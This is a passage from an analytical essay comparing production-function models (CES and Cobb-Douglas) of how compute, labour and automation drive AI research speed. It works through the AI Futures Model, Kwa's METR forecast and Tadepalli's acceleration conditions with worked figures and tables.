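When ρ = −1, the formula becomes 1/R = w/C + (1 − w)/L. This is the time a project takes if a share w of it is spent waiting for experiments and the rest is spent on people's work, with no overlap between the two. If each takes half the time, ten times as much compute makes the project 1.8 times as fast. Infinite compute would remove the waiting, but the project would still be only twice as fast.

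Cobb-Douglas is the case ρ = 0. Setting ρ to zero in the formula would mean dividing by zero, so the result has to come from values of ρ very close to zero. For these, C^ρ is approximately 1 + ρ · ln C, and the same holds for labour. The sum inside the brackets is then about 1 + ρ · (w · ln C + (1 − w) · ln L). Its logarithm is about ρ · (w · ln C + (1 − w) · ln L), and the outer power of 1/ρ cancels the ρ. This leaves ln R = w · ln C + (1 − w) · ln L, or

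R = C^w · L^(1 − w)

which has no ceiling.

At the other extreme, as ρ falls towards minus infinity, research output approaches the smaller of C and L. A company that starts with the two in balance gains nothing from more compute unless it also adds labour. Individual experiments may well work like this, since each needs a certain number of chips and a certain amount of a researcher's attention. But the company as a whole can still be more flexible. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows that firms that each use inputs in fixed proportions can, under some further assumptions, add up to an economy with a CES production function. By analogy, an AI company with more compute could shift towards projects that need more of it.

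If ρ is positive, there is no ceiling, and compute can produce research without any labour. This is possible, since Whitfill and Wu estimated that labour and compute are substitutes in one version of their analysis and complements in another.

### How high the ceiling is

The table gives the highest speed that research can reach with unlimited compute and constant labour, as a multiple of its starting speed.

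| ρ | σ | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 2 | 3.3 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 4 | 11 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 5.9 | 32 | 412 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 11 | 102 | 3,060 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 35 | 1,024 | 169,000 |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | none | none | none |

Halving ρ squares the ceiling. With equal weights, moving ρ from −0.2 to −0.1 raises the ceiling from 32 to 1,024. When ρ is close to zero, an error in ρ too small for any existing study to detect can therefore change the ceiling tenfold or more.

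The share weight, w, matters just as much. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets w to 0.5 throughout and calls it less important for its purposes. But at ρ = −0.15, raising w from 0.3 to 0.7 multiplies the ceiling by nearly 300.

To see what w means, consider the elasticity of research output with respect to compute. In a CES function it is

w · C^ρ / (w · C^ρ + (1 − w) · L^ρ)

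At the start, when C and L are both 1, this elasticity equals w, so a weight of 0.5 means that 1% more compute would produce 0.5% more research. Under Cobb-Douglas, the elasticity stays at w as compute grows. If ρ is negative, it falls towards zero, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that substitutability controls how fast. With w = 0.5 and ρ = −0.155, the AI Futures Model's median, the elasticity falls to 0.41 after a tenfold increase in compute, 0.26 after a thousandfold increase and 0.11 after a millionfold increase.

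The share weight therefore depends on the starting date. A forecaster who started the calculation after the thousandfold increase would have to use a weight of 0.26. The remaining speed-up would be at most 6.7-fold, because research would already be 13 times as fast as before.

Equal weights are also hard to reconcile with Kwa's range for labour's share, which corresponds to a w between 0.65 and 0.88. Combining that range with the AI Futures Model's ρ of −0.155 puts the ceiling between about 870 and 870,000. There would still be a ceiling, but it might be so high that no company would ever get near it.

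### How the AI Futures Model builds up research output

The model's December 2025 version uses a CES function twice, first to combine different coding tasks and then to combine coding with experiments.

It treats coding as a large number of tasks. For each task, it adds the labour of human programmers to that of any AI systems that can do the task. It then combines the tasks with ρ = −2, an elasticity of substitution of one third, so plenty of labour on some tasks does little to make up for a shortage on others.

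Suppose AI systems could do half the coding tasks at almost no cost, and the programmers all moved to the other half. Each remaining task would get twice as much human labour. With ρ = −2, the company's total coding labour would rise by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. In Kwa's forecast, which allows no substitution between tasks, it would only double.

The model next accounts for people and AI systems getting in each other's way by raising coding labour to a power of about 0.5. This converts parallel labour (the number of workers) into serial labour (how much faster one line of work goes), so a hundred times as many programmers are worth the same as the original programmers working ten times as fast.

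Experiment compute has diminishing returns of its own. The model raises it to a power of about 0.65, so ten times as many chips count as 4.5 times as much experimental input. A second CES function then combines this with serial coding labour to give what the model calls experiment throughput, X:

X = (w · (C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − w) · (L^0.5)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here L is coding labour and the median value of ρ is −0.155.

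Finally, the model multiplies throughput by research taste, T, to get research output:

R = T · X

Research taste is skill in setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from their results. The median researcher at a company has a taste of 1. A researcher better than 99.9% of colleagues has a taste of 3.7 and gets 3.7 times as much as the median researcher from the same number of experiments. AI systems' taste improves with effective compute, and they replace researchers whose taste is worse than theirs. Research output then enters the law of motion that Kwa uses for software efficiency, S.

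The C in the formula for X is experiment compute only. The model divides a company's total compute in fixed percentages between experiments, training and running AI coders. If the total grew without limit, the company would also have more AI coders and better models, so labour and taste would not stay constant. The ceiling therefore answers Lifland's objection in its narrow form, in which only experiment compute grows. (A model can also have a ceiling because some tasks remain human-only, as they can in Tadepalli's.)

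### Where the parameters come from

AI Futures Project says data support only some of the model's parameter values and "the rest are intuitive guesses". Nobody has run an AI company with unlimited compute, so the ceiling must be one of the guesses.

One way to choose w and ρ is to guess the ceilings themselves. If unlimited labour with constant compute would make research A times as fast, the formula gives w = A^ρ. If unlimited compute with constant labour would make it B times as fast, then 1 − w = B^ρ. The two weights add up to 1, so

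A^ρ + B^ρ = 1

and a guess for each ceiling determines both ρ and w. For example, ceilings of 15 for unlimited labour and 1,000 for unlimited compute give a ρ of −0.155 and a w of 0.66. This is the same ρ as the AI Futures Model's median, yet the ceiling on compute is more than ten times as high as it would be with equal weights. It is also the upper end of the 100-fold to 1,000-fold speed-up that Kwa expects from infinite compute.

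The model's inputs include an estimate of how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour, with a 90% interval of 2 to 201 times the current speed. If B stays at 1,000, this range for A gives ρ from −0.26 to −0.11. The range excludes zero, the Cobb-Douglas value, as it would for any pair of finite ceilings. A forecaster who guesses finite ceilings has already ruled out Cobb-Douglas, so the resulting ρ isn't evidence against it. Kwa nevertheless reports that the AI Futures Model's plausible range for ρ includes zero.

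Guesses about more moderate changes can determine the power on compute. For example, another of the model's inputs is how much research would slow down with a tenth of the experiment compute. If w is 0.66 and ρ is −0.155, a power of 0.65 implies that research would continue at 36% of its current speed. Such slowdowns are easier to estimate than the effect of infinite compute, because researchers have some experience of working with fewer chips.

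Lifland and colleagues have revised the model twice in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* mainly changed the inputs based on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete, and made minor changes to one forecaster's assumptions about progress after AI automates coding. On 16 August, Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead published a larger update for AI Futures Project. It added two ways to predict when AI will automate coding, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on AI companies' revenue. It also began to simulate the training runs that companies need before they can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast progress less likely in the model.

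The August update also changed the assumptions about research taste. Based on a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research, Lifland raised the assumed advantage of top researchers over median ones from 3.7-fold to 4-fold, and assumed that AI systems' taste improves somewhat faster. Neither update contained a new ρ or a different function for combining labour with compute.

### How research slows before it reaches the ceiling

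The next table compares the two functions with equal weights and constant labour and taste. The last two columns also raise compute to the power of 0.65, as the AI Futures Model does.

| Increase in experiment compute | Cobb-Douglas | CES, ρ = −0.155 | Cobb-Douglas, compute to the power 0.65 | CES, compute to the power 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 100-fold | 10 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
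| 1,000-fold | 32 | 13 | 9.4 | 6.4 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1,000 | 43 | 89 | 21 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 88 | unlimited | 88 |

Cobb-Douglas and the CES function give nearly the same amount of research after a tenfold increase in compute. After a thousandfold increase, Cobb-Douglas gives 2.4 times as much as CES, and after a millionfold increase it gives 23 times as much.

The two functions give different results long before the CES function nears its ceiling. Even with a million times as much compute, the CES function gives slightly less than half of its maximum. If compute is also raised to the power of 0.65, reaching half of the maximum takes about 2.4 billion times as much compute. For the amounts of compute a company might actually buy, how quickly the gain from each doubling shrinks matters more than the ceiling.

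*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* makes a similar comparison for growing labour and constant compute. It finds that the choice of ρ between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference when labour grows by one to three orders of magnitude, but a large difference after five. This understates the difference at three orders of magnitude. With equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up research 32-fold at ρ = 0 but only 10-fold at ρ = −0.2.

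The table also shows that complementarity is not always the main reason for slower research. At a thousandfold increase in compute, switching from Cobb-Douglas to the CES function lowers the speed-up from 32 to 13. Keeping Cobb-Douglas but raising compute to the power of 0.65 lowers it more, to 9.4, even though research then has no ceiling. The CES function has the greater effect only at much larger increases. Two forecasters can therefore disagree about infinite compute but agree about a thousandfold increase, or the reverse.

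### What a ceiling leaves open

Even with a ceiling on research output, software can eventually reach any level of efficiency. With the values used earlier, research at 88 times its initial speed would make software 1,000 times as efficient in just under a year. At that speed, a millionfold improvement would take about 87 years.

The ceiling can also rise. In the basic CES function it is proportional to labour, so a company that doubles its staff doubles its maximum speed. In the AI Futures Model it is proportional to research taste and to the square root of coding labour. With equal weights, a hundredfold increase in coding labour would raise the ceiling from 88 to about 875. If every researcher had the taste of one in the top 0.1%, the ceiling for the original staff would be about 320. Predicting whether a shortage of labour will stop progress therefore requires forecasts of labour and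 taste as well as a value for ρ.

A modeller could also set a ceiling by keeping Cobb-Douglas but ignoring compute beyond, say, a thousand times today's amount. This would remove the infinite speed that Lifland finds implausible, but it would make further compute useless even to a company that had hired a million more researchers. The CES function avoids this because compute stays useful as long as labour grows with it.

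Both functions still assume that one formula applies across an enormous range. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* points out that economists often estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. Using that estimate to predict what happens after a thousandfold change assumes that ρ stays constant throughout. The essay adds that, as far as its author knows, economists use the CES form for its convenient theoretical properties and have little direct evidence for it.

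The value of ρ may well change with the inputs, because a company with a great deal of one input can reorganise its research around it. AI Futures Project argues that a company with vast amounts of labour can move to research that depends less on experiments. The December model leaves this out, which Lifland gives as a reason to expect somewhat faster progress than the model predicts. A company with vast compute might similarly choose methods that need many experiments and little thought, which would raise ρ. But it might also run out of opportunities to use such methods, after which extra compute would help even less than a constant ρ implies.

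*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* builds a production function for AI models from scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's error from quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. It estimates the formula from a computer-vision model trained in 80 different settings. The inputs are complements, but the function is not CES, so no single ρ describes them. Training a model differs from doing research, and the result does not show what a better function for research would look like.

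Whether there is a ceiling depends on ρ at extreme ratios of compute to labour. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1 at today's ratio but rises to 1 as compute grows, research output can still increase without limit. Even a perfect measurement of ρ at today's AI companies would therefore not show whether a ceiling exists.

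## How much the choice of function changes a forecast

A forecaster only needs to know how research output behaves over the amounts of labour and compute that companies will have during the forecast period, not what infinite compute would do. Kwa's second reply to Lifland is that the ratio of compute to labour changes too little in this period for the choice of function to matter much. Kwa's model is small enough that a reader can check this by hand.

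### Kwa's model

The model consists of two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C · S))^v)

The first is the usual law of motion with a Cobb-Douglas function for research output. L is the number of human researchers and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI systems can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each of these gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human labour, and the model's effective labour is L/(1 − f). When AI can do 99% of the tasks, people can do the last 1% a hundred times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much the slow part of a program limits its overall speed.

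The second equation is a logistic curve, which rises from 0 towards 1 in an S shape as effective compute, C · S, grows. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how steep the curve is. Effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(1/v) to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%, and by the same factor again to reach 88%. When METR first published the text on 10 February, it described automation as depending on software efficiency alone, although the equation already used effective compute. METR corrected the description the next day.

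The forecast rests on these assumptions:

| Quantity | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency, S, in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Automated share, f, in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of the exponents, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Sum of the exponents, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty exponent, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human researchers, L | double every year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
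| Compute, C | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then 2-fold in 2030, slowing to 1.25-fold by 2058 |

Kwa draws the uncertain values independently from triangular distributions, so values near the ends of a range are rare.

Kwa kept the model small partly because one parameter of the AI Futures Model, which controls how quickly AI systems progress to longer tasks, can move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa also deliberately made some assumptions conservative. In the model, AI never automates all of the research, however capable it becomes, and extra work on one task cannot make up for a shortage on another. The first version listed a third conservative assumption, that the length of the tasks AI can complete does not grow faster than exponentially. METR removed it from the list a day later without changing the equations or the ranges.

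Kwa says Cobb-Douglas is the only difference from the AI Futures Model that makes the predicted arrival of AI earlier. Another assumption arguably has the same effect. In Kwa's model, a task that AI can do never holds up the others, whereas in the AI Futures Model, AI at first does such tasks only somewhat faster than people.

### What the model predicts

In most of Kwa's simulations, AI can do 99% of AI research and development by the early to mid-2030s. Kwa gives the median date as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another. By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times its initial level, and software efficiency is at least 1,000 times higher. The upper figure for software efficiency is 10 million times in the summary and 100 million times in the list of findings.

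The midpoints of the ranges give a path close to the median. The table below uses α = 0.21, ζ = 0.69 and β = 0.65, as before, with 1/v = 2.85 and an initial automated share of 37.5%. It assumes the fast growth of staff and compute lasts through 2029. Every figure except the automated share is a multiple of its January 2026 value.

| January | Automated share | Human researchers | Compute | Research output | Software efficiency | Compute per unit of effective labour |
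|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 37.5% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2028 | 77% | 4 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 19 | 0.63 |
| 2030 | 95% | 16 | 46 | 42 | 360 | 0.24 |
| 2033 | 99.2% | 21 | 340 | 270 | 11,000 | 0.21 |
| 2035 | 99.7% | 26 | 1,200 | 850 | 76,000 | 0.20 |

Automation passes 99% of tasks in the second half of 2032. By January 2033, compute has made research 56 times as fast, hiring 1.9 times and automation only 2.5 times. Automation has such a small effect because the exponent on labour is only 0.21. It gives each remaining task 78 times as much human labour as in 2026, but this makes research only 78^0.21, or 2.5, times as fast.

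### Why labour and compute stay fairly balanced

The last column of the table shows what Kwa calls the parallel ratio, which compares raw quantities of compute and effective labour. The ratio falls about fivefold in the table. Kwa says it changes by 10- to 100-fold during the period, most in the fastest runs, but stays around 1:1 in runs that reach 99% automation around 2034.

The ratio falls when effective labour grows faster than compute. In the midpoint run this happens until 2030, because companies double their staff every year while automation frees people from more and more tasks. After that, staff growth slows to 10% a year. Effective labour and compute then grow at nearly the same rate, and the ratio settles at about a fifth of its initial value. If automation is slower, effective labour grows less and the ratio hardly falls.

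The serial ratio, C^ζ / (L/(1 − f))^α, compares how much compute and effective labour contribute to the speed of research after diminishing returns. In the midpoint run, it rises about 12-fold by 2033. Effective labour grows 1,650-fold by then and compute grows 340-fold. Because labour has an exponent of 0.21, its growth makes research only 4.7 times faster, while the growth in compute makes it 56 times faster. Compute therefore accounts for most of the growth in research output, even though there is less compute per unit of effective labour than at the start.

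### Replacing Cobb-Douglas with a CES function

With Cobb-Douglas, the inputs of January 2033 make research 267 times as fast as in 2026. A CES function with the same initial elasticities and the AI Futures Model's median ρ of −0.155 lowers this to 259 times. Even if the scarcer input alone determined the speed, research would still be 192 times as fast. Research output grows by about 80% a year at that stage, so the drop from 267 to 192 is equivalent to a delay of roughly half a year.

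The difference is larger in the fastest runs. If effective labour grows 100 times as much as compute, which is the top of Kwa's range, the CES function with ρ = −0.155 gives about 20% less research than Cobb-Douglas. This is still small next to the uncertainty in the other parameters, so the second reply holds for Kwa's own forecast.

An online commenter, basil.halperin, reached a similar conclusion by replacing the model's Cobb-Douglas function with a CES function of labour and compute. This delayed 99% automation by perhaps two years. The commenter had expected substitutability to be crucial, and described that as the consensus among economists.

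The date moves so little partly because much slower research would not delay automation much. If research output in the midpoint run depended only on the number of human researchers, neither extra chips nor AI workers would speed up research. Automation would still reach 99% in 2035, less than three years later than in the original run, because more compute would still make AI systems more capable (effective compute is C · S).

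Lifland replied to Kwa that the ratio does not stay this small in the AI Futures Model, which allows AI to automate coding completely. But Lifland said Cobb-Douglas seems a reasonable approximation in Kwa's model, because that model rules out full automation.

In Kwa's model, the supply of people always limits effective labour. Even if an AI system does its own tasks almost instantly, people still need time to do the rest. In the AI Futures Model, the automated share of coding follows a logistic curve that would level off at 105%, so it reaches 100% at some finite level of capability. From then on, a company can add coding labour just by running more AI coders, and each chip can run more of them as software becomes more efficient. If efficiency rose 11,000-fold, as in the midpoint run by 2033, coding labour per chip would rise about as much, while in Kwa's model effective labour per chip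 rises only fivefold.

The choice of function then matters more. In the AI Futures Model, an 11,000-fold increase in parallel coding labour is equivalent to about a 105-fold increase in serial labour. With experiment compute fixed and equal weights, this makes research 10 times as fast under Cobb-Douglas and 6.8 times as fast with ρ = −0.155. The difference grows as a company adds more AI coders. AI Futures Project expects coding improvements to matter less and less at this stage, because the company runs short of experiment compute. The project's fastest scenarios depend on improvements in research taste instead.

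### What determines the date instead

In a second test, the commenter basil.halperin switched off software progress by setting β to 10^12, which makes further improvement practically impossible once software has improved at all. Everything else stayed the same, and the model still gave 99% automation by 2045.

With software efficiency constant, research output no longer affects the forecast, so the first equation is not needed. Compute still grows along the path Kwa specified, and automation rises with it along the logistic curve. The midpoint run gives a similar result, with 98% automation in 2045 and 99% in 2049. Software progress therefore brings the date forward by many years, but the model reaches 99% automation without it because Kwa assumes that compute will keep growing and that effective compute will keep producing automation.

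The slope of the automation curve, v, strongly affects how much effective compute must grow. Going from 37.5% to 99% automation requires growth by a factor of 165^(1/v), which is about 2 million at the midpoint of Kwa's range for 1/v and about 2,100 and 2 billion at the ends. Changing only the slope in the midpoint run moves the date of 99% automation from the end of 2028 to 2037, a far larger change than any plausible value of ρ produces.

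In Kwa's own sensitivity analysis, 1/v and β also have the largest effects on the date. The median moves past 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6, the value at which effective compute must grow 37-fold to raise automation from 50% to 73%. A β of 0.9 moves the median to 2034. Labour's share of the exponents has little effect. Kwa's explanation is that both inputs grow fast, so shifting weight from one to the other changes research output only modestly.

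Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. This conclusion depends heavily on the logistic curve, which Kwa uses because it is the simplest curve that stays between 0 and 1. The curve also matches the intuition that, once AI does most of the research, each further gain in capability automates a constant fraction of what remains.

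The second reason is that the curve makes a strong assumption about the last tasks: going from 98% to 99% automation takes about as much progress as going from 96% to 98%. But the last tasks may require unusual judgement or have little training data. If automation stopped at 98%, AI would never reach Kwa's milestone, yet research output in January 2033 would be only about 17% lower with the same staff and compute. The date of 99% automation is therefore mainly a prediction about which tasks AI will be able to do, and a poor guide to how fast research will go.

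There is little evidence about the curve's shape. Kwa doubts that anyone can test the model on past data, because AI automated very little research before 2025. Repeated studies of how much AI speeds up researchers and yearly counts of the tasks companies automate could help. Neither would directly show how hard the last few per cent of tasks will be to automate.

The February forecast's inputs may already be out of date. In July, Kwa wrote in another note for METR that compute was tripling every year, slightly faster than the forecast assumed. Kwa also estimated that coding agents had made researchers at Anthropic about 2.5 times as productive. In the midpoint run, the corresponding quantity, 1/(1 − f), does not reach 2.5 until January 2027. The July estimate measures serial speed, which helps more than the same increase in the number of workers, so the gap may be wider than it looks. But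 the estimate covers only one company, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with it.

### Why automation does not make progress accelerate

Better software automates more research, which produces better software. This feedback can sustain an acceleration in Kwa's model only if the product αv is larger than β. The logistic equation can be rearranged as

1 / (1 − f) = 1 + (C · S / E)^v

When effective compute is far above E, the 1 on the right hardly matters, so effective labour is close to L · (C · S / E)^v. Substituting this into the law of motion gives

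dS/dt ≈ L^α · E^(−αv) · C^(ζ + αv) · S^(1 − β + αv)

Suppose the company now stops hiring and buys no more chips. Only S can change, and dividing both sides by S shows that its growth rate is proportional to

S^(αv − β)

The exponent combines two opposing effects. As S rises, automation speeds up research in proportion to S^(αv), while further improvements get harder to find in proportion to S^β. If αv is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next, and S would reach infinity in a finite time. If αv is smaller than β, progress slows down.

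Software progress would accelerate only if αv exceeded β, which never happens within Kwa's ranges. With α at most 0.35 and v at most 1/1.5, αv is at most 0.23, while β is at least 0.3. The midpoints are much further from the threshold, with αv at 0.07 and β at 0.65. At those values, automation slows the decline in software's growth rate, which falls by a factor of 3.8 with each tenfold improvement in software instead of 4.5.

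The condition is even harder to meet before automation is complete. When the automated share is f, a 1% rise in software efficiency increases effective labour by only vf per cent, so acceleration would require αvf to exceed β. At 50% automation, the feedback is half as strong as it would be at full automation.

The first version of Kwa's METR text said that growth faster than exponential was impossible unless the inputs themselves grew that fast. The revised version says only that growth "happens to be subexponential" given certain parameter choices and a model that leaves out research taste. The derivation supports the revision, because the same equations would produce acceleration if β were 0.2 and αv were 0.23.

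With the midpoint values of α and β, acceleration would require v to be above 3.1. At that threshold, a 38% increase in effective compute would raise automation from 50% to 73%, whereas the midpoint of Kwa's range for v requires a 17-fold increase. The condition for acceleration also depends on ruling out full automation. If AI could do every task, effective labour would grow in proportion to C · S instead of (C · S)^v, and acceleration would require α to exceed β. Kwa's ranges allow this only at their extremes.

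Growing inputs can still keep software improving quickly. If staff grow at the rate g_L and compute at the rate g_C, software efficiency approaches the long-run growth rate

(α · g_L + (ζ + αv) · g_C) / (β − αv)

With a fixed staff and compute growing 2.6-fold a year, this gives growth of 3.5-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold without automation. When compute growth has slowed to 1.25-fold a year and staff grow by 10%, it gives only 1.4-fold. In the midpoint run, software improves 4.6-fold in 2026 but only 2.5-fold in 2034, even though research output has risen 850-fold by then.

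## When compute also supplies the labour

Lifland's objection is about a company whose compute grows while its labour does not. Once AI systems can do research, a company can use some of its new chips to run more AI researchers. Inference compute then supplies labour, so both inputs to the production function grow together.

Suppose AI could do all the work of human researchers and always ran on the same share of the company's chips. With the exponents used earlier (α = 0.21 and ζ = 0.69), ten times as much compute would make research 7.9 times as fast, compared with 4.9 times if labour stayed constant. A CES function with constant returns to scale would give a tenfold speed-up for any ρ, so research speed would have no upper limit under either function.

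As long as some tasks need people, however, the number of people can limit research. How much it does so depends on how many such tasks remain and whether plentiful work on the other tasks can make up for a shortage of human work.

### Amdahl's law

Consider a project that takes researchers 100 days. If AI does half of the work instantly, people still need 50 days for the rest, so the project goes twice as fast. In general, when AI does a fraction f of the work in no time, the speed-up is

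1 / (1 − f)

This is Amdahl's law, which Kwa's forecast applies to labour. Raising the share of work that is automated from 98% to 99% doubles the speed, while raising it from 50% to 51% increases the speed by only 2%.

More compute can only bring the company closer to this limit unless it also increases f. If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast as people, the project takes 19 days and goes 5.3 times as fast. Infinitely fast AI would raise the speedup to 10 times.

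In the METR forecast, f starts between 25% and 50%, which means that AI already made researchers 1.33 to 2 times as productive in January 2026.

### A ceiling set by human tasks

Amdahl's law allows no substitution between tasks. Tadepalli uses a more general model, in which AI research consists of a continuum of tasks. People can do all of them and AI can do a fraction f. On a task that AI can do, human and AI labour are perfect substitutes, so they add up. Only people do the remaining tasks.

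The company has a fixed number of researchers, L, and a fixed stock of inference compute, which supplies AI labour, N, measured in equivalent human researchers. Research output, R, is a CES function of the amount of work, r, done on each task: the average of r^ρ over all tasks, raised to the power 1/ρ. The elasticity σ = 1/(1 − ρ) therefore applies between research tasks and need not equal the elasticity between labour and experiment compute.

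The company divides its people and AI systems among the tasks so as to get the most research. If AI labour is plentiful, all the people work on the tasks that only they can do, and research output is

R = (f^(1/σ) · N^ρ + (1 − f)^(1/σ) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

This holds as long as f is below N/(L + N). Above that point, AI labour is spread so thinly over the automated tasks that some people return to them. Every task then gets the same amount of work, and research output is L + N.

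Now suppose inference compute is unlimited, so N is infinite. Because ρ is negative, the first term disappears, as the compute term did in the earlier CES function. What remains is the ceiling:

R → L · (1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ))

This ceiling combines two effects. First, people who no longer work on the automated tasks can move to the others, which multiplies the labour on each of those by 1/(1 − f), as in Amdahl's law. Second, unlimited work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the scarcity of human work, which raises the ceiling by a further factor of (1 − f)^(−σ/(1 − σ)). At σ = 0.61 and f = 0.9, the first factor is 10 and the second is 37.

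The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of what the same people could do without AI:

| Automated share | σ = 0 (Amdahl's law) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 6 | 59 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 370 | 760,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 130,000 | 580 billion |

As σ approaches 1, the exponent 1/(1 − σ) grows without limit, and so does the ceiling for any positive f. At σ = 1 the tasks combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, and there is no ceiling even if AI can do only a tenth of the tasks.

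Tadepalli takes a central value of 0.61 from Epoch AI's GATE model and considers values from 0 to 0.83. GATE and similar models base this number on how capital and labour substitute for each other in the wider economy. Tadepalli says no estimate exists for AI research itself, so the 130,000 in the table could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

A company would also need an enormous amount of AI labour to approach the higher ceilings. With a thousand AI researchers for every human and σ = 0.61, research would be about 6 times as fast at 50% automation, 210 times at 90% and 960 times at 99%. At 50%, the company has almost reached its ceiling, so only more automation would help much. At 99%, it is still far below its ceiling because the supply of AI labour limits research.

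### Two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration

Tadepalli uses this model to ask when AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in human labour or physical compute. As AI technology improves, AI systems can do more of the tasks (capability) and each chip does more work on the tasks they can already do (efficiency). Tadepalli describes these changes with three equations:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1 − β)

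1 − f = A^(−μ)

N = c · Z · A^η

A is the level of AI technology, Z is the physical stock of inference compute, and δ and c are constants. The first equation is the law of motion, where λ represents the stepping-on-toes effect. In the others, a 1% rise in A cuts the human-only share by μ% and raises AI labour by η%. The automated share approaches 100% but never reaches it.

Progress keeps accelerating only if two returns are both above 1:

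- Efficiency returns: λη/β
- Capability returns: λμ/((1 − σ)β)

Efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles when total research so far doubles. If they are above 1, each doubling of research supplies more than enough AI labour for the next. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling set by human tasks doubles when total research doubles.

If AI's efficiency improves quickly but its capability does not, AI does its own tasks ever faster while the tasks that still need people slow research down. Growth in research output is then limited by how fast AI's capability improves. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol's observation that the slowest-improving parts of an economy come to dominate its costs.

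If capability improves but efficiency does not, the company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. Suppose it has 100 researchers and AI labour worth another 900. Raising the automated share from 50% to 90% increases research from 4.2 to 10 times what the 100 researchers could do alone (at σ = 0.61). After that, further automation adds nothing, because total labour is still 1,000. Efficiency improvements increase the number of researchers, as population growth does in Jones's theory of economic growth.

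The efficiency condition matters only because inference compute is limited. With unlimited compute, AI labour would be unlimited too, research would always be at the ceiling, and acceleration would depend on the capability condition alone. This is in effect the case in Kwa's forecast, where AI labour never limits research. In Tadepalli's terms, capability returns are αv/β, which is about 0.11 at the midpoint of Kwa's ranges and far too low for acceleration.

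### What recent data imply

Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency returns (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability returns (0.60 to 8.22). Both are above 1, though the efficiency estimate is only slightly above.

The efficiency estimate divides the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research labour. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. The 2.5-fold figure is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. The other half is split among three estimates of training efficiency, including one of only a 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 from improvements that work equally well at any scale.

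The result is close to 1 in large part because of this average. Dropping the lowest estimate and scaling up the other weights would raise efficiency returns to 1.26. Tadepalli also considers counting experiment compute as a research input, which would lower efficiency returns to 0.80 because research inputs would then have grown about 3.2-fold a year.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli estimates it from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to better software. Converting longer horizons into a larger automated share also requires an estimate of how much research work consists of long tasks. Tadepalli bases this estimate on 96 tasks that METR paid skilled people to complete. In the resulting model, each doubling of the time horizon automates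 60% of the remaining human work.

This conversion rests on little data. Tadepalli's central estimate uses the range of tasks that took people longer than four hours, but only 15 tasks fall in that range, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. METR designed the tasks to test AI, so they have clearer goals and are easier to score than most research, and none resembles a project that takes months.

The implied pace of automation also seems too fast. If horizons keep growing at the measured rate, the share of research that only humans can do shrinks more than 12-fold a year. Automation would rise from 50% to 96% within a year, whereas going from 37.5% to 95% takes four years in the midpoint run of Kwa's model. If long tasks were much more common, at the bottom of Tadepalli's range, capability returns would fall to about 1.4. They would fall to 0.5 if tasks also could not substitute for one another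 at all.

To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges:

| Condition met | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both (self-sustaining acceleration) | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an acceleration, because the data are too noisy and mostly describe the past. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of simulations, and this finding is somewhat firmer. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs, more than all the other inputs combined.

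The capability condition holds in 85% of the simulations (the shares in the table are rounded), so acceleration would be much more common if AI labour were unlimited. But unlimited labour requires abundant inference compute, and the model leaves out experiment and training compute. A company with plenty of AI researchers might still lack the chips to test their ideas, in which case the AI Futures Model's ceiling would apply.

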